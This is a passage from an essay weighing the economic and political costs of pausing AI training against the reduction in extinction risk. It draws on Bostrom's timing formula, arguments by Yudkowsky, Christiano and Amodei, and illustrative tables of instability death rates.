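Keeping the costs separate also prevents double counting. Suppose a two-year pause lowers later output by 4.9 percent and raises the chance of a populist government by 2 percentage points. Funke and colleagues found that populist governments leave incomes about 10 percent lower, so the expected loss of output rises by 0.2 points, to 5.1 percent. To avoid counting those 0.2 points twice, any separate estimate of the harm from political instability should cover only what output leaves out, such as deaths, lost freedoms and the persecution of minorities.

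The harms of war can also be counted twice. Ruined factories belong under lost income and deaths under the death rate. An analyst who also values each death at $10 million and adds the total to lost output has counted the deaths twice. The same mistake is possible with zero-sum thinking. If it does harm by helping extremists win elections, the analyst should count the damage they do in office and not add the attitude as a separate harm. Hostility to immigrants is different because it hurts them even if it doesn't change who wins.

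### Instability in the timing formula

Bostrom's formula for the best launch date includes m<sub>0</sub>, the yearly death rate before superintelligence. Let h be the extra yearly death rate from any instability that the pause causes. People then die at the rate m<sub>0</sub> + h during the wait, and the best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + h + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> + h − m<sub>1</sub>)].

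Bostrom does not make this calculation, and nobody has measured h, so the values in the table are illustrative. As in the earlier example, the extinction risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year.

| Extra yearly death rate (h) | Extra deaths a year among 8 billion people | Best delay if m<sub>0</sub> is 2.5% | Best delay if m<sub>0</sub> is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |
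| 0.004% | 300,000 | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 3.0 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.5% | 40 million | 2.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 1% | 80 million | 1.8 years | 4.6 years |

In recent years, wars have directly killed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 people a year worldwide. If a pause caused another 300,000 deaths a year, the best delay in the third column would shorten by about two days. The Second World War killed about 0.5 percent of the world's population a year. Violence on that scale throughout the wait would shorten the best delay from 3.2 years to 2.5.

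A pause would at most make such a war more likely, so h should be an average over the possible outcomes. A war as deadly as the Second World War would kill about 3 percent of humanity. If a pause raised the yearly chance of one by a percentage point, which is far more than the evidence on growth and conflict supports, h would be 0.03 percent and the best delay would shorten by 18 days.

The last column corrects the formula's death rate, which exaggerates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion, more than three times the real number. Most people die when they are old, so fewer would die during a short wait than the formula implies. With a realistic death rate of 0.8 percent, the best delay is 8.3 years. Instability shortens the delay by more at this rate than at 2.5 percent, but even with 80 million extra deaths a year,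 the best delay would be 4.6 years.

Instability might do more harm by disrupting safety work. Governments dealing with riots or a war scare may neglect AI, and hostile countries are less likely to let each other's inspectors in. If the risk fell by 15 percent a year instead of 20, a two-year pause would reduce it from 20 percent to 14.5 percent rather than 12.8. The difference, about 1.7 percentage points, is much larger than the 0.2 points that an h of 0.1 percent adds to each person's chance of dying over the same two years. People who worry about stagnation would therefore have a stronger case if they showed that it makes countries worse at managing AI, but the studies of growth and politics don't test this.

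### If the fear is a war that ends civilisation

A war that ended civilisation would also deprive humanity of its future, a loss the formula leaves out. But extinction through AI would be just as bad, so the fair comparison is between the probabilities of the two.

In the base case, a two-year pause reduces the risk from AI from 20 percent to 12.8 percent. To cancel that gain, the pause would have to add about an 8 percent chance of a war that ends civilisation. A much smaller chance would be enough if the pause achieved little. For example, if it reduced the risk from AI only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent, an added chance of about 0.2 percent, or one in 500, would cancel the gain.

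Suppose the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war is 0.1 percent, and slower growth raises it by a tenth, to 0.11 percent. Two years of slower growth would then add 0.02 percentage points of risk, a tenth of even the smaller safety gain. It isn't clear that slower growth would raise the chance at all, because wars between states have more often followed good economic times than bad ones.

### Yudkowsky's question

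In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether slower economic growth would improve the odds of safe AI. He had grown up thinking of growth as one of the main sources of human welfare. He wanted to know whether a decent person should avoid chances to speed it up, but he was not proposing to slow the world economy on purpose.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarises Yudkowsky's argument that safety research depends on insights that build on one another, while many people can build AI in parallel. Suppose safety needs 20 years of thinking that extra researchers cannot shorten, and a fast-growing economy can build dangerous AI in 15 years but a slow-growing one needs 25. Only the slow-growing economy leaves enough time to solve the safety problem. Yudkowsky also thought that raw computing power, which a richer world has more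 of, would help unsafe AI more than safe AI.

Several of the replies he received still matter. One was that if safety research slows as much as everything else, safety research and advanced AI will finish in the same order, only later. Another was that wars do not become more frequent as technology speeds up, so a faster-growing world would have fewer of them before it reached advanced AI. A third anticipated the stagnation argument, suggesting that slow growth would make society "more bitter and cutthroat" just when AI requires trust. Others added that voters in a slump might take technological risks to restore growth and be less willing to listen to people who urge caution.

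A critic also objected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on a long list of claims, and put the chance that they were all true at below 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. He said the same method could have "shown" that a moon landing was impossible. His warning applies equally to the stagnation argument. For example, the 24 percent estimate for its four steps leaves out any route from slow growth to conflict that doesn't involve zero-sum thinking, such as the one that seems to occur among poor farmers.

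Yudkowsky asked about growth in general, whereas a training pause would slow AI and let safety research continue. The case for a pause therefore doesn't depend on whether safety research is harder to divide among many people. That claim also looks weaker than it did in 2013, because researchers now experiment on real models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and can run more experiments with more computing power.

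### Christiano on progress and the long run

In "On Progress and Prosperity" (2014), the safety researcher Paul Christiano examines the common argument that because progress has made life better so far, more of it must be good for the future. He accepts the premise. Better technology clearly improves the lives of the people who have it, and he thinks society underrates those gains. He says growth should probably be an overwhelming priority for anyone concerned only with the next few generations.

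He argues that the same reasoning fails for the very long run because growth has to end. He borrows a calculation from the economist Robin Hanson, also quoted by a commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If growth continued at a hundredth of its current rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10<sup>140</sup> times as much as modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live in a world where progress has largely ended, whether it got there early or late. If the world of 1800 had become the world of 1900 overnight, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but everything since would just have happened a hundred years sooner.

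Christiano argues that because most dangers that could permanently damage humanity are man-made, faster progress brings both the dangers and the solutions sooner, so the effect depends on which kind of progress speeds up. He accepts that there is some evidence that growth makes people nicer, which could help them handle dangerous technology, but he considers this effect too speculative to decide the question.

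Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes a case where faster progress is harmful. If some invention will inevitably end humanity soon after its discovery, then advancing all progress by a year brings the end forward by a year, and humanity loses a year of existence. Delaying all progress by a year would give people an extra year at roughly today's standard of living. If the end came on a fixed date, say because of an asteroid, a delay would instead deprive humanity of a year at the highest standard of living it could have reached.

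One critic replied to Christiano that threats of this second kind are rare in any given year but add up over time. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 10 percent, and a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared for it. This is a reason to avoid centuries of stagnation, but a two-year pause would add a risk of 0.02 percent.

Another objection comes from a commenter on the same Amodei interview, who doubts that many people care as much about the world thousands of years from now as about the next few decades. Someone who cares more about the next few decades will give the income and medicine lost to a pause much more weight than Christiano does. This disagreement about values affects how long a pause should last but has little to do with instability.

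### Nine percent growth instead of ten

The August 2025 interview contains the best-known attempt to quantify how much economic growth caution would sacrifice. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the big risk was that slowing AI would deprive people of its benefits. Amodei replied that he understood the stakes because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he described the real choice as accepting 9 percent economic growth instead of 10 and using the difference to "buy insurance against all of these risks".

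After ten years, an average income of $50,000 would grow to about $118,400 with 9 percent growth and $129,700 with 10 percent. The insurance would cost 9 percent of income by then, leaving the country about a year behind. The loss from a lower growth rate keeps increasing, unlike the loss from a single delay, and reaches about 17 percent after twenty years.

Whether slower growth is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. In Jones's model of a one-time risk, with γ at 2 and no medical benefits, accepting 9 percent growth forever instead of 10 is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. For people who think the chance is 10 percent, that means reducing it by only about a fiftieth. At 9 percent growth, incomes would still double every eight years, so the lost point seems unlikely to make anyone feel that wealth was fixed.

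Amodei did not explain how he chose these numbers, and in the same interview he said he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing. He thought rival countries would not stop and noted that any slowdown would face opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. His remark therefore supports safety measures that slow AI slightly, but it is not an estimate of what a full pause would cost.

### When a failed pause counts against trying

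One reply to Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire is that most of the items describe failed pauses. If a pause drives research underground, exempts the military or lets some countries cheat, then AI has not really paused. The same reply includes an objection to his item about recession and zero-sum thinking, which is that the world was prosperous before it had advanced AI.

The reply is right that a failed pause doesn't show that a successful one would be bad. But governments can only choose to attempt a pause. Suppose a successful pause would cut extinction risk by 2 percentage points and a failed one would raise it by 1 point. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than one in three. The reply's point about prosperity answers the claim that growth would be zero without advanced AI. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a recession, because a country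 that was rich before an investment boom can still have a slump when the boom ends.

The ways a pause could fail also depend on which of Bostrom's three forms it takes. A leading company can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This avoids most of the dangers he lists and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban with effective inspection could avoid those exemptions but is the most likely to become permanent.

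### A delay of weeks

Anthropic, for example, is using up its lead by postponing its next training run by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company as saying it did this to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

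A six-week pause would cost the economy very little, even if it stopped progress across the whole industry. Later output would be about 0.3 percent lower if AI would otherwise have raised growth to 4.5 percent, and about 1.1 percent lower if it would have raised growth to 12 percent. Few people would notice, and nothing in the research on attitudes or voting suggests a political effect.

A delay this short needs no measures to soften its cost, but its safety gain is small too. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, delaying superintelligence by six weeks would cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. If one company's delay postponed superintelligence by only three days, the reduction would be about 0.04 points. The delay could achieve more if it stops someone from stealing a dangerous model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic is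 moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could continue to help after training resumes.

### A coordinated two-year training pause

In the pause considered here, the United States, China and any other country with advanced AI would stop training more capable models for two years. In the 4.5 percent case, later output would be up to 4.9 percent lower, or about 2.5 percent lower if existing models supply half of the gain. In the 12 percent case, the loss could reach 18 percent.

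Most people would not feel a pause directly, because their incomes would keep rising and they would keep the AI tools they already use. They would feel a recession if the pause caused one, and this is the main way it could lead to instability. Shareholders, data centre builders and Taiwan would suffer first.

The safety gain is much less certain than the cost. The risk falls to 12.8 percent in the base case, but only to about 18 percent if safety research reduces it by just 5 percent a year. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

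Uncertainty about the rate of safety progress matters more than instability, which changes the formula's result only at death tolls on the scale of a world war. At Bostrom's death rate, a two-year pause in the base case is better for people alive today than an immediate launch unless instability kills about 150 million people a year. If the risk falls by only 5 percent a year, the pause is not worthwhile for them even without instability. With the more realistic death rate of 0.8 percent, the pause is worthwhile even at that slower rate of progress, unless instability kills about 40 million people a year. If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting is not worthwhile under any version of the formula.

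Governments could reduce the cost in several ways. Leaving existing models in use would preserve perhaps half of the growth. Advance notice would give investors and builders time to adjust, but it would also tempt companies to start their largest training runs before the deadline. A government could avoid that by limiting the size of new runs immediately and lowering the limit in steps. Income support would cost much less than a recession. If a pause put 500,000 Americans out of work, paying each of them $40,000 for a year would cost $20 billion, or 0.06 percent of GDP. Central banks could also cut interest rates.

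The late pause that Bostrom favours might improve safety the most, but by then AI may have been raising incomes quickly for years. Taking away growth that people are used to is probably riskier politically than preventing growth from speeding up.

### An indefinite moratorium

Instability deserves the most weight when a ban is long. If AI would have brought 4.5 percent growth, a ban would leave output 22 percent lower after ten years than it would have been with AI, and 53 percent lower after thirty. People might not feel poorer while their incomes kept rising, but they could come to resent the ban if other countries pulled ahead or if growth without AI faded.

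A longer pause also prolongs any yearly harm. Instability that killed 8 million people a year would kill 16 million during a two-year pause and 240 million during a thirty-year ban. But delaying medical advances could lead to far more deaths. At 62 million deaths a year, nearly 2 billion people would die in those thirty years, and a successful superintelligence might have saved most of them. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, delayed medicine is therefore a stronger objection to a long ban than stagnation is.

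The possible safety gain is also the largest, since a ban could last until researchers solved the problem. For people who give great weight to future generations, that could justify all of these costs. But the gain depends on decades of enforcement, and on governments lifting the ban once it is safe. Bostrom suggests they might keep putting it off, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but never wants to do it right now. Supporters of a ban reply that it shouldn't have a fixed end date and should end only when people agree that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking.

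Regular reviews against published safety tests would be a compromise that gives the public some reason to expect the pause to end. Exempting specialised medical AI would do the most to reduce the harm of a pause. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. Funding other technologies would help sustain growth, and redistributive taxes would spread the gains more widely.

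### Broad limits on deployment

Governments could instead restrict the use of AI across much of the economy while companies continued to develop it. If two-year limits covered only existing models, later output might be about 2.5 percent lower in the 4.5 percent case. If they also covered new models, the loss would be up to 4.9 percent in that case and up to 18 percent in the 12 percent case.

People would feel these limits sooner than the other policies because they would lose tools they rely on, as Italian programmers did in 2023. Firms that had reorganised around AI would have to change back. But some workers would keep jobs that AI might have taken, so the limits could calm them while angering others.

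Limits on use can reduce fraud, cyberattacks and sudden job losses, but they do much less to prevent loss of control of a superintelligence if companies can still train one and use it internally. This is why the power that Amodei proposes would also cover internal use. For the same economic cost, a training pause would probably reduce catastrophic risk more than limits on use would.

Narrower rules would keep most of the benefit and cost much less. Governments could restrict the uses most likely to cause serious harm and leave medicine, education and routine office work alone. They could exempt systems that firms already run and give businesses enough notice to plan. If a limit put people out of work, wage insurance could help them.
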